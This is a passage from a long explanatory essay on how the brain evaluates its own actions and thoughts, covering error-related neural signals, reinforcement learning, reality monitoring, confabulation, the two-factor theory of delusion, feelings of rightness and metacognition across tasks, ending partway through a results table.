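Botvinick and colleagues proposed in 2001 that the anterior cingulate detects conflict between possible responses. The Stroop task illustrates the idea. Someone sees the word "blue" in green ink and has to name the colour of the ink. The ink activates the answer "green", but the habit of reading activates "blue". In simplified form,

conflict = a × b

where a and b are the strengths of the two responses on a scale from 0 to 1. Strengths of 0.9 and 0.1 give a conflict of 0.09, while strengths of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

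A conflict detector can pick up errors without knowing which answer is right. Suppose the person hastily says "blue" when "blue" has a strength of 0.8 and "green" only 0.1. As the brain finishes processing the ink, "green" rises to 0.7 while "blue" is still at 0.6. Conflict, the product of the two strengths, therefore rises from 0.08 to 0.42 just after the answer. *Dissociable Processes of Cognitive Control during Error and Non-Error Conflicts* (Hendrick, Ide and colleagues, 2010) describes the second half of the hypothesis, in which the detector directs prefrontal activity to adjust what the person does.

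Holroyd and Coles proposed in 2002 that the signal instead marks an outcome worse than expected. Neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger, become less active when an expected reward doesn't arrive. They suggested that these neurons also become less active after a slip, because slips tend to lead to lost rewards, and that the drop in dopamine produces the voltage over the frontal lobes. This would explain why a similar voltage appears when people find out from outside feedback that they have done badly.

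Fu, Sajad and colleagues favour a third explanation, in which the brain compares the action it made with the action it intended. When the brain selects a movement, it sends a copy of the command back to the frontal cortex. Neurons there compare the copy with a prediction of the action that would have suited the goal. Some neurons respond when the two differ, and others when they match.

Evidence from patients with brain damage provides some support for this. In patients with damage to the parts of the thalamus that would relay the copy, the error signal disappeared and the patients became worse at detecting their errors. The signal was largely normal in a patient who had lost sensory feedback from the body. The brain therefore seems to check the command rather than wait to feel the movement.

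The evidence on rewards is more mixed. In a macaque frontal area that helps control eye movements, some neurons signalled errors and others signalled changes in reward, and only the error neurons' activity predicted the size of the voltage. But many error neurons in the macaque anterior cingulate also responded when an expected reward did not arrive. Holroyd and Coles may therefore be partly right about the anterior cingulate, even if the signal begins elsewhere as a simple mismatch.

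A good test would be to record from dopamine neurons and frontal error neurons at the same time. If the dopamine neurons responded first, that would support Holroyd and Coles. *Performance error-related activity in monkey striatum during social interactions* cites human recordings in which an error signal appeared in the globus pallidus, a structure deep in the brain, before it appeared in the cortex. This supports Holroyd and Coles only indirectly, because the globus pallidus does not consist of dopamine neurons.

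### What single neurons reveal

Many imaging studies supported the conflict account by showing more activity in the medial frontal cortex when responses compete. *A thin line between conflict and reaction time effects* points out that people also take longer on those trials, and that activity in this region rises with response time. Brain scans are also too slow to separate conflict during the decision from what happens just after it.

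Fu, Beam and colleagues (2022), in *The geometry of domain-general performance monitoring in the human medial frontal cortex*, avoided some of these problems by recording from single neurons. Caltech's *To Err Is Human* explains that the 34 participants had electrodes in their brains for tests before possible epilepsy surgery. They did the Stroop task and a second task in which they saw three digits and pressed the button for the one that differed. For 311 the answer is 3, but people are tempted to press 1 because the 1 is repeated and the 3 is in the first position.

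People make mistakes on the two tasks for different reasons, but errors in both produced similar patterns of activity across the recorded neurons. Activity in the same population also differed depending on which task the person had got wrong. A brain region that received the shared pattern could respond to any mistake, while one that received the task-specific pattern could help to correct it.

The recordings also complicate the conflict account. Some neurons signalled conflict after people had overcome it and answered correctly. Caltech goes slightly too far in presenting this as evidence against the theory that the brain detects conflict while making a decision, because Fu, Sajad and colleagues report that other human neurons signal conflict during the decision. A bigger problem for the theory is that those neurons are distinct from the ones that signal errors, so the error signal is probably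 not just a delayed conflict signal.

It is less clear how general these signals are. *Cognitive Control* describes a study that recorded electrical activity inside the brain during three conflict tasks and found that conflict signals from one task did not carry over to the others. That study measured conflict rather than errors, and its electrodes pooled the activity of many neurons, so the two results may be compatible. Ueli Rutishauser, who helped lead the Caltech study, said his team still doesn't know how the error signal arises or why it is so fast.

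If Fu, Sajad and colleagues are right, the system compares actions with intentions. This is a separable mechanism, but it would miss many false thoughts. It can detect the mistake when someone works out that 47 plus 38 is 85 but writes 75. If the person instead forgets to carry the one and believes the answer is 75, they will write what they intended, and the system will have no mismatch to detect unless another process has also worked out the right answer.

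Fu, Sajad and colleagues describe a study of fast typists that illustrates the difference. The experimenters secretly corrected some of the typists' mistakes on the screen and inserted mistakes into correctly typed words. In their explicit judgements, the typists tended to accept what they saw on the screen as their own work. But they slowed down only after mistakes they had really made.

The close match between humans and macaques makes it plausible that part of this machinery is inherited. But Fu, Sajad and colleagues also think error neurons might emerge as people learn particular tasks. Recording from the same neurons while someone learned several new tasks would help decide between these possibilities.

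### How the brain learns what not to do

People detect a slip too late to prevent it, but the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, help them avoid a bad action before they start it. The basal ganglia form loops with the cortex. In a common simplified account, the cortex generates several possible actions at once, and the basal ganglia suppress all but the one with the strongest support.

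Experience changes which actions get through. Models of reinforcement learning describe the process with a prediction error,

δ = r + V(next) − V(now)

where r is the reward or penalty that has just arrived, V(now) is how good the current step seemed, and V(next) is how good the next one seems.

Suppose a child expects touching a shiny kettle to be worth 2, but gets a burn worth −10 and nothing else follows. The error is −10 + 0 − 2, or −12. If the child's estimate moves halfway towards the result, touching the kettle is now worth −4. Next time, walking towards the kettle has a value of 0 but leads to a step worth −4, so the error is −4 and the value of walking towards it falls to −2. After enough repetitions, steps well before the burn also have negative values, which act as an early warning.

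Dopamine neurons behave much as this formula predicts. They fire more than usual after an unexpected reward and less when an expected one does not arrive. In the striatum, the main input to the basal ganglia, one pathway promotes actions and another suppresses them. A rise in dopamine tends to strengthen the first pathway, and a dip tends to strengthen the second.

Parkinson's disease provides some of the best evidence for this in humans, because it destroys dopamine neurons. Frank and colleagues reported in 2004 that patients off their medication learned better from bad results than from good ones. Medication that raised their dopamine reversed the pattern. The two pathways are more complicated than this, but there is strong evidence that dopamine and the basal ganglia help animals learn which actions to avoid. In its basic form, the system judges how rewarding an action will be, which is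 much simpler than judging a thought.

### Could the same loop score thoughts?

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, theorises that the brain treats thinking a thought much like taking an action, and keeps or drops the thought according to how well it scores. He presents this as his own view, not as a consensus among neuroscientists.

Suppose someone is considering eating some sweets. According to Byrnes, the process goes roughly as follows:

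1. The cortex settles on the thought "I'm going to eat those sweets".
2. Perhaps hundreds or thousands of small predictors assess the thought. Each has learned to predict a different signal from the hypothalamus or brainstem, such as a sweet taste, pain or the release of a stress hormone.
3. The hypothalamus and brainstem combine these predictions with other information, such as how hungry the person is, and produce an overall score for how good or bad the thought is.
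4. If the score is high, the thought persists and can lead to action. If it is low, the cortex drops the thought and produces another.
5. The taste of the sweets, or its absence, then trains the predictors to do better next time.

The predictors allow inherited wiring to respond to learned thoughts. Genes cannot specify a response to the thought of going to a particular café, because nobody is born knowing about the café. But they could specify wiring that responds to a prediction of sweetness or pain. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes says that the cortex largely learns from scratch, while evolved mechanisms in the hypothalamus and brainstem are the ultimate source of all human motivation. People would therefore inherit the design of the system that evaluates thoughts, but would have to learn how to evaluate almost every particular thought.

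One of the predictors guesses the overall score, and the brainstem can accept or override its guess. Byrnes supports this with an experiment in which rats learned that a cue came before a disgustingly salty liquid. When the rats later became short of salt, they approached the cue eagerly, although they had never enjoyed the liquid. A system that relied only on the cue's past value would have kept avoiding it. This is good evidence that bodily needs can change the value of a prediction immediately, but the experiment tested responses to a cue, not the rejection of an idea.

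Other evidence suggests that animals consider options one after another. When rats pause at a fork in a maze, activity in the hippocampus sometimes represents one route and then the other. Byrnes thinks people compare thoughts in the same way. For instance, someone might imagine going to the gym, then to a café, and return to the thought of the gym if the café seems worse. But the recordings don't show whether the basal ganglia drop the worse thought the same way they suppress an action, so that part is still a conjecture.

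His claim that the cortex learns from scratch is also controversial. Byrnes thinks the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly would probably agree with most of it, but expects evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker and the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum to disagree strongly. If the critics are right and the cortex contains inherited modules, some of the machinery for evaluating thoughts could be there too.

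Even if Byrnes is right about the loop, it scores a thought by whether it is good or bad for the person, not by whether it is true. The thought "I left the stove on" is unpleasant but may well be correct, and a person whose brain dropped every unpleasant thought would be in danger.

In Byrnes's theory, the main constraint on false thoughts is what people see and have learned about the world, which limits the thoughts the cortex can settle on. Someone looking at an empty desk can imagine a cat on it but cannot make themselves see one. The score could still help someone correct a wrong sum, but some other process would first have to make the answer look wrong. A person who had learned that mistakes lead to trouble might then find the answer unpleasant and try again.

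### Telling imagination from perception

Imagining an object activates many of the same brain areas as seeing it. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea argue that this overlap is efficient. Someone wondering whether a couch will fit through a door can imagine turning it because their visual system has already learned how objects look as they turn. A separate system for imagination would need its own copy of that knowledge. The drawback of sharing is that activity in the visual system could come from either seeing or imagining.

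Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, tested how people tell what they see from what they imagine. They gave each participant only one critical trial, because people quickly learn to expect real images once they have seen one. The results suggested that imagined and perceived signals mix, and that people judge something to be real when the combined signal is strong enough.

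For example, suppose the threshold for seeming real is 1. An imagined pattern with a strength of 0.6 would seem imaginary, and a faint real pattern with a strength of 0.5 might go unnoticed. Together they reach 1.1, and the person reports seeing a pattern. A very vivid imagined pattern could also cross the threshold without any input from the eyes.

In *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality*, Dijkstra, von Rein and colleagues (2025) looked for this signal in the brain. Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality* describes the experiment. People in a scanner looked at a static-like background while imagining stripes that sloped left or right. Half the time, the background contained faint real stripes. When people imagined the same pattern they were looking for, they were more likely to say they saw it, even if it was not there.

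Activity in the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, reflected the combined strength of imagination and perception and predicted when people would confuse the two. Live Science's *Strikingly simple 'dial' in the brain may help it distinguish imagination* adds that activity in the anterior insula rose along with it. The researchers think the insula receives the signal from the fusiform gyrus and applies the threshold for judging an image real. They have not yet tested whether stimulating the fusiform gyrus makes images seem more real, so the evidence that it causes these judgements is incomplete.

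Nakamura and Lau (2025), in *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence*, treat the result as evidence that higher brain regions monitor perceptual signals for more than confidence. That is reasonable if the anterior insula assesses activity elsewhere in the visual system. But a threshold on signal strength is a very simple assessment. Someone could apply it to decide whether there were stripes on the screen without representing their own thinking, like the person who says "unsure" because a pattern looks faint.

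A fixed threshold also can't be the whole explanation. Dijkstra told Scientific American that someone who imagines a pink elephant very vividly will probably still not believe it is real, because pink elephants do not exist. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea consider two other clues, similar to those people use to tell real memories from imagined ones. One is rich sensory detail, which suggests perception, although people sometimes need fine detail to imagine something usefully. The other is deliberate control, which suggests imagination, but some images arise unbidden, and people also deliberately control their attention when they look at real things.

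They conclude that no single clue works every time, so the brain needs a flexible process that weighs several clues together. They suggest, as a possibility for future research, that prefrontal circuits involved in metacognition might do this. Such a process would come closer to evaluating thoughts themselves, because it would take into account where an idea came from and whether it made sense.

### A network that learns to spot fakes

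Gershman (2019), in *The Generative Adversarial Brain*, compares reality monitoring with a type of machine learning that uses two networks. A generator produces artificial data, such as pictures of faces, and a discriminator tries to tell them from real data. Each improves by competing with the other. If the discriminator sees equal numbers of real and artificial examples, its best estimate that a given one is real is

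P(real) = R / (R + S)

where R is how often real data look like that example and S is how often the generator's data do. If an example is nine times as common among real data, the estimate is 90%. When the generator becomes perfect, R always equals S and the discriminator can only guess.

Gershman suggests that visual areas of the brain act as the generator and part of the anterior prefrontal cortex acts as the discriminator. He uses this to explain why people feel that they see patterned wallpaper clearly at the edge of their vision, although their eyes supply little detail there. The generator fills in the pattern well enough for the discriminator to accept it. People can be just as sure that the wallpaper continues behind their head, but they don't feel that they see it, because the generator doesn't produce a convincing version of it.

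Some evidence links this part of the brain to reality monitoring. Gershman cites studies in which a region near the midline of the anterior prefrontal cortex became active when people tried to remember whether they had seen or imagined an object. People with schizophrenia had less activity there during such tasks. Fu, Sajad and colleagues also note that this ability varies with the shape of a fold near the anterior cingulate, which about 70% of people have. These are correlations, though, and the region could be retrieving details of the memory rather than judging whether it is real.

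Gershman calls his discussion of the brain "rampantly speculative". A discriminator, like the confidence output in Webb and colleagues' network, needs feedback to learn, and it is not clear what in the brain would signal which examples are real. Gershman also leaves open which biologically plausible learning rule could train the two parts. His proposal does make the testable prediction that people with a faulty discriminator should learn from imagined events as if they were real, which would gradually distort their knowledge of the world.

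The comparison shows how a separable mechanism for reality monitoring could develop through learning. The discriminator has a distinct job, but it can learn what a fake looks like without having that knowledge built in. Its job is narrower than judging whether a thought is true. A person can correctly classify a thought as imagined and still not know whether what they imagined will happen.

### Memories from the wrong time

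Some people with brain damage tell false stories about their own lives without meaning to deceive anyone, which neurologists call confabulation. Armin Schnider studied patients who acted on these stories. One woman wanted to leave the hospital to feed her baby, although her child was over 30. Patients like her often have damage to the rear of the orbitofrontal cortex or to areas connected to it.

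Schnider showed confabulating patients a series of pictures, some of which appeared more than once, and asked them to say when a picture repeated. Later they saw the same pictures in a new order and had to ignore the first series, counting a picture as a repeat only if it had already appeared in the second. They made many more false reports in the second series than in the first, and this increase distinguished them from other patients with severe memory loss. The confabulating patients recognised the pictures but could not tell whether they remembered them from the current series.

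He concluded that the orbitofrontal cortex helps filter out memories that have no bearing on the present, before people consciously consider them. The woman's thought that her baby needed feeding had once been true. On this account, her brain failed to mark it as out of date.

Schnider and his colleagues later linked the problem to difficulty in learning that an expected result no longer occurs. This fits the rat experiments described earlier, in which the orbitofrontal cortex helped rats predict whether water would come. A system that detects when expected events fail to happen could both update predictions and help people reject some false ideas about the present. It would not need to examine ideas in general.

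### Does a broken belief evaluator cause delusions?

The two-factor theory of delusion proposes something closer to a general evaluator of thoughts. Its main example is Capgras delusion, in which someone believes that an impostor has replaced a loved one. *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions* explains that most people have a stronger automatic bodily response to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones. People with Capgras delusion lack this difference. They recognise a loved one's face, but it may not feel familiar, which could give them the idea that the person is an impostor.

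The psychologist Max Coltheart and his colleagues argue that this strange experience is not enough to cause the delusion. Some people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, also lack the normal bodily response to familiar faces but have no delusion. The theory therefore adds a second factor, damage to a system that would normally reject the idea. Its supporters usually place this system in the right frontal lobe.

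Bayes' rule, which describes how to combine evidence with prior beliefs, illustrates what the system might do. Suppose a man thinks the odds that an impostor has replaced his wife are one in a million. Then she feels unfamiliar to him, which would be 1,000 times as likely if she were an impostor. Multiplying the original odds by 1,000 gives odds of one in 1,000, so he should still be about 99.9% sure that she is his wife. If he ignored how unlikely impostors are and started with even odds, he would be about 99.9% sure that she was an impostor.

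The psychologist Ryan McKay suggested that the second factor is a bias of this kind, towards whatever explains the experience best. He was responding to a problem in Coltheart's version, in which patients cannot take in evidence against the delusion. According to Gershman, McKay asked why patients could take in the strange experience but not later evidence against their explanation of it.

Corlett (2019) challenged the case for two factors more broadly. He went back to an earlier paper's descriptions of the bodily responses and brain injuries of the four patients with ventromedial damage whom supporters of the theory often cite. The patients' loss of bodily response was not limited to familiar faces, so their experience may have differed from that of people with Capgras delusion. He also questioned whether their brain damage had spared the supposed belief evaluator. If it had not, then according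 to the theory they should have been deluded.

McKay replied that supporters of the theory had already dealt with the first point and that Corlett had overstated the second. Corlett accepted that the reply softened some of his criticisms, but he did not change his mind about the theory. In *Challenges or misunderstandings?*, Nie (2019) separately defended the theory's logic. Whoever is right, four patients are a weak basis for concluding that the brain has a separate system for evaluating beliefs.

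Corlett prefers an explanation based on prediction errors, the differences between what the brain expects and what happens. If these signals are faulty, ordinary events can seem significant and drive people towards strange beliefs. A single fault could then cause both the odd experience and the odd conclusion. Gershman objects that the signals would have to be very noisy to make someone believe in an impostor, and that tests of perception have not found more internal noise in people with schizophrenia. But *Prediction error, ketamine and psychosis* argues that the two theories may describe the same problem at different levels.

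### Where the damage leads

Darby and colleagues (2017) collected 17 cases in which brain damage had caused people to misidentify someone or something familiar, as in Capgras delusion. The damage was in different places, so no single site could explain all of the cases. The researchers instead used a map of the brain's functional connections to find which regions normally work with each damaged site (Oxford University Press, 2016).

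Harvard University (2016) reports that all 17 sites were connected to the retrosplenial cortex, towards the back of the brain, which seems to help people perceive familiarity. Sixteen were also connected to a region in the right ventral frontal cortex that the researchers associated with evaluating beliefs. In 15 comparison cases, where brain damage had caused other kinds of delusion, the damaged sites were connected to the frontal region but not to the retrosplenial cortex.

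The two-factor theory predicts this pattern. Trouble with familiarity would explain what the delusion is about, and trouble with evaluation would explain why the person believes it. The pattern also shows how one injury could produce both factors, if the injured site is connected to both regions.

However, the map cannot show that either region had stopped working properly in these patients. The frontal region's role in belief evaluation is also uncertain. *Capgras Delusion in Posterior Cortical Atrophy* describes the right ventral frontal cortex and anterior insula as the regions that respond most in imaging studies when something violates people's expectations, and treats this response as one component of belief evaluation. But a region could respond to a surprise without judging whether a belief is true, and a theorist who attributes the delusion to prediction errors would also expect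 such a region to be involved.

In *Unimpaired abduction to alien abduction*, Sullivan-Bissett argues that damage to the frontal lobes does not by itself prove that a patient reasons abnormally. Someone might reach a strange belief by ordinary reasoning about a very strange experience, so researchers would have to test the reasoning itself. *Conspiracy Beliefs and Monothematic Delusions* calls the two-factor theory probably the current orthodoxy, but argues that the second factors researchers have proposed do not identify anything abnormal in how people form or keep these beliefs.

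The patients' other beliefs pose a further problem, because someone whose general evaluator of thoughts had failed should accept false ideas of every kind. But *A Mental Files Approach to Delusional Misidentification* points out that several patients seem strikingly normal outside the narrow subject of their delusion. Supporters can reply that a faulty evaluator does little harm until an abnormal experience suggests an idea it should reject, since most people are seldom tempted to believe in impostors.

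That reply is plausible, and researchers could test it by giving misleading evidence for implausible claims to two groups of patients with similar frontal damage, one with the delusion and one without. The claims would have nothing to do with the people the deluded patients misidentify. If the deluded patients accepted more of the claims, but could still understand the evidence and reason normally about ordinary subjects, the case for a separable evaluator of beliefs would be much stronger. If they rejected the claims as readily as the other group, something specific to familiarity would better explain their delusion.

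## Do findings about simple decisions extend to checking an argument?

Most of the brain evidence so far comes from people judging dots, striped patterns and lists of words. The Sudoku imaging study is one of the few exceptions. An argument, unlike a cloud of moving dots, has several steps, and any of them can fail, so there may be no single quantity like the strength of the motion for confidence to depend on. People can also go back through an argument they doubt, but after a brief display they have to rely on whatever their brain kept.

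The evidence from frontal lobe damage and stimulation applies to reasoning too if people evaluate arguments with the same mechanism they use to evaluate their decisions about dots, but it may not if they evaluate arguments only by reasoning further.

### The feeling of rightness

When an answer comes to mind immediately, people usually have a sense of how right it is, which the psychologist Valerie Thompson calls the feeling of rightness. In *Instinct vs Reason*, a summary of one of her talks, she describes it as a second-order judgement that explains why some intuitions are so compelling.

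*Meta-Reasoning* (Ackerman and Thompson, 2017) reviews experiments on how the feeling of rightness affects reasoning. Participants give the first answer that comes to mind, rate how right it feels, and then take as long as they like to reconsider. To keep the first answer intuitive, researchers often set a deadline or give participants a second task to do at the same time. Thompson and colleagues reported in 2011 that when an answer felt strongly right, people spent little time reconsidering and rarely changed it. When the feeling was weak, they thought for longer and changed their answer more often. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the feeling is monitoring and the decision to think again is control.

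The feeling can be misleading because it depends on clues that are only loosely related to accuracy. Answers that come to mind quickly tend to feel right whether or not they are. In one experiment that Ackerman and Thompson describe, people judged whether proposed solutions to anagrams, equations and word puzzles were correct. They accepted more solutions, both right and wrong, when the solution appeared 50 milliseconds after the problem than when it appeared after 150 or 300 milliseconds. Stewart, Risko and Fugelsang (2023), in *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning*, varied how long it took people to enter their answers and found no effect on the feeling. It probably depends mainly on how fast the answer forms in the mind.

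This makes the feeling of rightness look much like confidence about dots, where people also infer how likely they are to be right from whatever clues they have. One difference favours calling the feeling self-evaluation: the speed of an answer is a fact about the person's own thinking, unlike the faintness of a pattern. But people could use that speed as a clue without representing it as a fact about their thinking, just as they use differences in the sound reaching each ear to locate its source without knowing that they do.

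Harder problems take longer, and people's standards change as they work. When researchers ask for a confidence rating every few seconds, confidence usually rises over time, but people also become willing to answer with less of it. They sometimes give answers in which they are only 20% confident, even when they could say "I don't know". This shifting standard resembles the unsteady boundaries in Shekhar and Rahnev's model, except that it drifts in a predictable direction.

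People can also feel that they have made a mistake. In one task, they see three numbers, such as 12, 21 and 30, and say whether the middle one is the average of the other two. They report a stronger feeling of error after wrong answers than after right ones. Ackerman and Thompson point out that participants in these experiments couldn't correct their answers, so it isn't clear whether the feeling would have made them think again. The feeling of error may also be only a very weak feeling of rightness.

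In the two-answer experiments, people often kept their first answer after reconsidering. When their final answer was right, it had often been right from the start. The feeling of rightness may therefore predict rethinking quite well without leading people to correct many wrong answers.

### Noticing the bat-and-ball mistake

A well-known problem shows what it would take to catch a reasoning error. Together, a bat and a ball cost $1.10. The bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, so what is the price of the ball? Most people answer 10 cents. But as Mata, Ferreira and Sherman (2013) explain, the bat would then cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs b dollars,

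b + (b + 1.00) = 1.10

so b is 0.05, and the ball costs 5 cents.

Someone who has just thought "10 cents" could discover the mistake by adding up the two prices, which is ordinary arithmetic and needs no special evaluator. Alternatively, they might have a weaker, competing intuition that the ball must cost less. A conflict detector of the kind Botvinick proposed could respond to this competition without identifying which answer was right. Or they might have only a vague sense of having skipped over the words "more than". The system that compares actions with intentions would not detect this mistake, just as it would not detect a forgotten carry in a sum.

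Ackerman and Thompson regard the usual failure on the bat-and-ball problem as essentially metacognitive. Most people can solve the problem, but 10 cents feels right, or right enough, or they don't think the answer is worth more effort. This can't be the whole explanation, because Meyer and Frederick (2023) ran 59 studies of this and similar problems with more than 72,000 participants and found that many people stood by their intuition even when confronted with simple arithmetic that contradicted it. A stronger feeling of doubt would not have helped these people much.

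### Do people sense a conflict and ignore it?

The psychologist Wim De Neys has argued that people often sense that an intuitive answer conflicts with logic, even when they go on to give it. He compares problems in which intuition and logic disagree with similar problems in which they agree. For the bat-and-ball problem, he and his colleagues wrote a version without the words "more than", so that simple subtraction gives the right answer. In their 2013 study, people who got the original problem wrong were less confident in that answer than in their answer to the easier version. *Why Should We Study the Foreign Language Effect* summarises similar results from other problems, where people take longer to give the intuitive answer and remember more details of the problem when there is a conflict.

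*Smarter Than We Think*, a 2008 imaging study by De Neys, Oshin Vartanian and Vinod Goel, looked for the conflict in the brain. It used a classic problem about lawyers and engineers. Suppose a group contains 995 engineers and five lawyers, and the description of a randomly chosen member sounds like a lawyer. If the description fits ten times as large a share of lawyers as of engineers, the chance that this person is a lawyer is about 5% (odds of 5 × 10 to 995), yet many people answer "lawyer".

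The researchers monitored the anterior cingulate, the presumed conflict detector, and the lateral prefrontal cortex, which they expected to suppress the stereotyped answer. The lateral prefrontal cortex was active specifically when people avoided the stereotyped answer, while the anterior cingulate was active even when they gave it. De Neys and his colleagues concluded that people detect the bias in their thinking but fail to suppress it.

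That conclusion depends heavily on what activity in the anterior cingulate means, since it can also reflect response time or difficulty. The behavioural results have a similar weakness. A problem that suggests two answers is harder than one that suggests a single answer, so people could be less sure of their answers even without sensing that they had broken a rule of logic.

Other researchers found limits to the effect. Pennycook, Fugelsang and Koehler (2012) varied the proportions in problems like the one about lawyers and engineers. People who gave the stereotyped answer slowed down only when the proportions were extreme, as in 995 to five. Travers, Rolison and Feeney (2016) tracked the computer mouse as people chose between answers to problems like the bat and ball. People who chose the right answer tended to move towards the intuitive one first, but those who chose the intuitive answer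 showed no sign of the pull towards the right one that a felt conflict should have produced.

De Neys has since revised his account and now accepts that some people who answer wrongly show no sign of detecting a conflict. In his 2023 version, a problem can trigger several intuitions at once, including ones that agree with logic, and people become uncertain when the intuitions are about equally strong. For example, if "10 cents" has a strength of 0.8 and "less than 10 cents" has 0.2, the person answers without hesitation, but if the strengths are 0.6 and 0.5, they stop to think. The weaker intuition need not be conscious. *Using metacognitive cues to infer others' thinking* notes that people who answer intuitively tend to consider only one response, at least explicitly.

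The revised account is more plausible, and it also gives less reason to think the evaluator is specialised. It compares the strengths of two candidate answers, just as a first-order model compares evidence for left and right. De Neys thinks that logical intuitions come largely from practising basic principles until they become automatic. If so, the brain would not need a separate mechanism to check each thought against the rules of logic. People who had learned some arithmetic and probability would have a rival answer available, and ordinary uncertainty between the two answers would be enough to signal a possible error.

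### Resisting a believable conclusion

People also find it hard to judge whether an argument is valid separately from whether they believe its conclusion. For example, if no addictive things are cheap, and some cigarettes are cheap, then some cigarettes are not addictive. In a 1983 experiment by Evans, Barston and Pollard, only 46% of people accepted this argument as valid. When the same form of argument led to the conclusion that some addictive things are not cigarettes, 96% accepted it.

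Goel and Dolan (2003), in *Explaining modulation of reasoning by belief*, scanned 14 people while they judged arguments, some of which were invalid but had believable conclusions. For instance, if all computers are calculators and all calculators are machines, it doesn't follow that some machines are not computers, even though that is true. Participants were right 83% of the time when belief and logic agreed, and 65% when they conflicted.

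When an argument's logic conflicted with people's beliefs, a right inferior prefrontal area, on the lower outer side of the frontal lobe, was more active if they answered correctly. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex was more active if they followed their beliefs instead. Goel and Dolan suggested that the right prefrontal area was involved in monitoring and in suppressing the answer that fit people's beliefs, and that emotion might make people more likely to follow those beliefs.

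This is the closest any of these imaging studies comes to showing the brain reject a bad argument. But when Goel and Dolan compared all the conflicting arguments with all the others, whether or not people had judged them correctly, no area differed significantly. If the brain automatically detected every clash between belief and logic, some area should have differed, and De Neys's 2008 result suggests it should have been the anterior cingulate. With only fourteen participants, the study may have been too small to detect a difference.

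York University's *Fractionating the Rational Brain*, a summary of Goel's research, gives the right prefrontal cortex a critical role in "detecting and/or resolving" these conflicts. Detecting a conflict would be a form of self-evaluation, but resolving one might only mean holding back an answer. The second interpretation is at least as likely, because the right inferior frontal cortex also helps people stop a movement they are about to make. Supporters of the two-factor theory of delusion also place belief evaluation in the right frontal lobe, but that area is so large that the match is weak evidence for self-evaluation.

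### People reject their own arguments

*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson, Hall and Mercier, 2016) suggests that people can often spot a bad argument but don't look for flaws in their own. Participants solved short problems about what a shopper could conclude, and gave reasons for each answer. For example, if a shop sells apples and other fruit, and none of the apples are organic, then some of the fruit isn't organic, but the rest might be. Later, participants saw answers and reasons that supposedly came from other people who had disagreed with them, and decided whether to change their minds.

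For one problem, the researchers secretly presented each participant's own earlier answer and reasons as someone else's, and a different answer as the participant's own. Among the participants who didn't notice the swap, 56% in one experiment and 58% in another rejected the argument they had written themselves. They were more likely to reject it when their original answer was wrong, so they were not simply hostile to other people's ideas.

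The swap may exaggerate the effect a little, because people had a reason to defend the answer they believed was theirs. Still, the argument and the person's knowledge of logic were the same each time, and people examined the argument more closely when they thought it was someone else's. This supports distinguishing the ability to evaluate an argument from the tendency to use that ability on one's own arguments. It also fits the comparison with Dana and Eli, who judged the same dots. People who check their own answer by repeating the thoughts that led to it will repeat any mistake they made, and treating the argument as a stranger's may prompt them to think about it afresh.

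Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber explain the result with a larger theory, set out in a 2011 paper and in *The Enigma of Reason* (2017). They argue that humans have an evolved module for reasons. People use it to produce reasons that justify themselves and persuade others, and to evaluate other people's reasons when deciding whom to believe. Someone trying to persuade others gains little from looking for flaws in their own case, since listeners will point out the ones that matter, but a listener who accepts bad arguments may be exploited. The theory therefore predicts that people will be lazy and biased when evaluating their own reasons but demanding when evaluating other people's.

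Group discussion provides some of their best evidence. In one puzzle, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and people are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Moshman and Geil (1998) found that about 9% of people working alone solved a puzzle of this kind, compared with 75% of groups. For a group to succeed, someone has to find the answer and the others have to recognise that the argument for it is good.

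This claim about inherited design doesn't require a dedicated brain region, because Mercier and Sperber use "module" for a specialised mechanism of any size. If they are right, natural selection shaped the ability to judge arguments for use on other people, and we mostly use that same ability to evaluate our own reasoning. In that respect, their theory resembles the mindreading view of self-evaluation.

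Critics accept more of the evidence than of the theory. Chater and Oaksford (2018) agreed that reasoning is a kind of intuition, but asked in what sense, if any, it is a module. The philosopher Kim Sterelny replied in the same year that reasoning also helps individuals to solve practical problems, such as how to make a tool or track an animal, so persuasion need not be its main function. A simpler explanation of the card puzzle is that recognising a solution is often easier than finding one, as with a crossword, so the result need not reflect an evolved ability to evaluate arguments. Selective laziness is harder to explain this way, but people could learn from experience that others' arguments deserve more suspicion than their own.

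The theory would be easier to test if it predicted which arguments people evaluate well without training. Current evidence shows that people evaluate reasons better in some social settings than alone, but not whether they inherited this pattern or learned it from a lifetime of disagreements.

### Is it one skill or several?

Testing the same people on several tasks is another way to find out whether the findings about dots apply to reasoning. If people use one general ability to evaluate all their thoughts, those who judge their own answers well in one task should also do so in the others.

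*Human Metacognition Across Domains* (Rouault, McWilliams and colleagues, 2018) pooled the results of 19 experiments. Metacognitive sensitivity in one type of perceptual task, such as visual tasks, correlated at 0.55 with sensitivity in another, such as touch tasks. The correlation between perceptual and memory tasks was only 0.09 and was not statistically significant.

But imprecise measures can hide a real correlation. Suppose that the true correlation between two abilities is 0.6, and that each measure has a reliability of 0.4, where 1 would mean no measurement error at all. The correlation that researchers observe will be about

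0.6 × √(0.4 × 0.4) = 0.24

which a small study could easily miss.

Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, therefore tested 181 people and used a statistical model that accounts for the uncertainty in each person's score. Participants compared numbers of dots, remembered pairs of words, answered general knowledge questions, and did a working memory task in which they briefly saw a string such as 7A5N2. They then had to pick the option that combined the sum of the numbers with the letters, in this case 14AN. Meunier-Duperray, Mazancieux and colleagues (2025), in *Does age affect metacognition?*, used slightly altered versions of the four tasks with 443 people aged 18 to 79. The table shows how strongly M-ratio in one task correlated with M-ratio in another, and the same for bias.

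| Pair of tasks | M-ratio, 2020 | M-ratio, 2025 | Bias, 2020 | Bias, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots and word pairs | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
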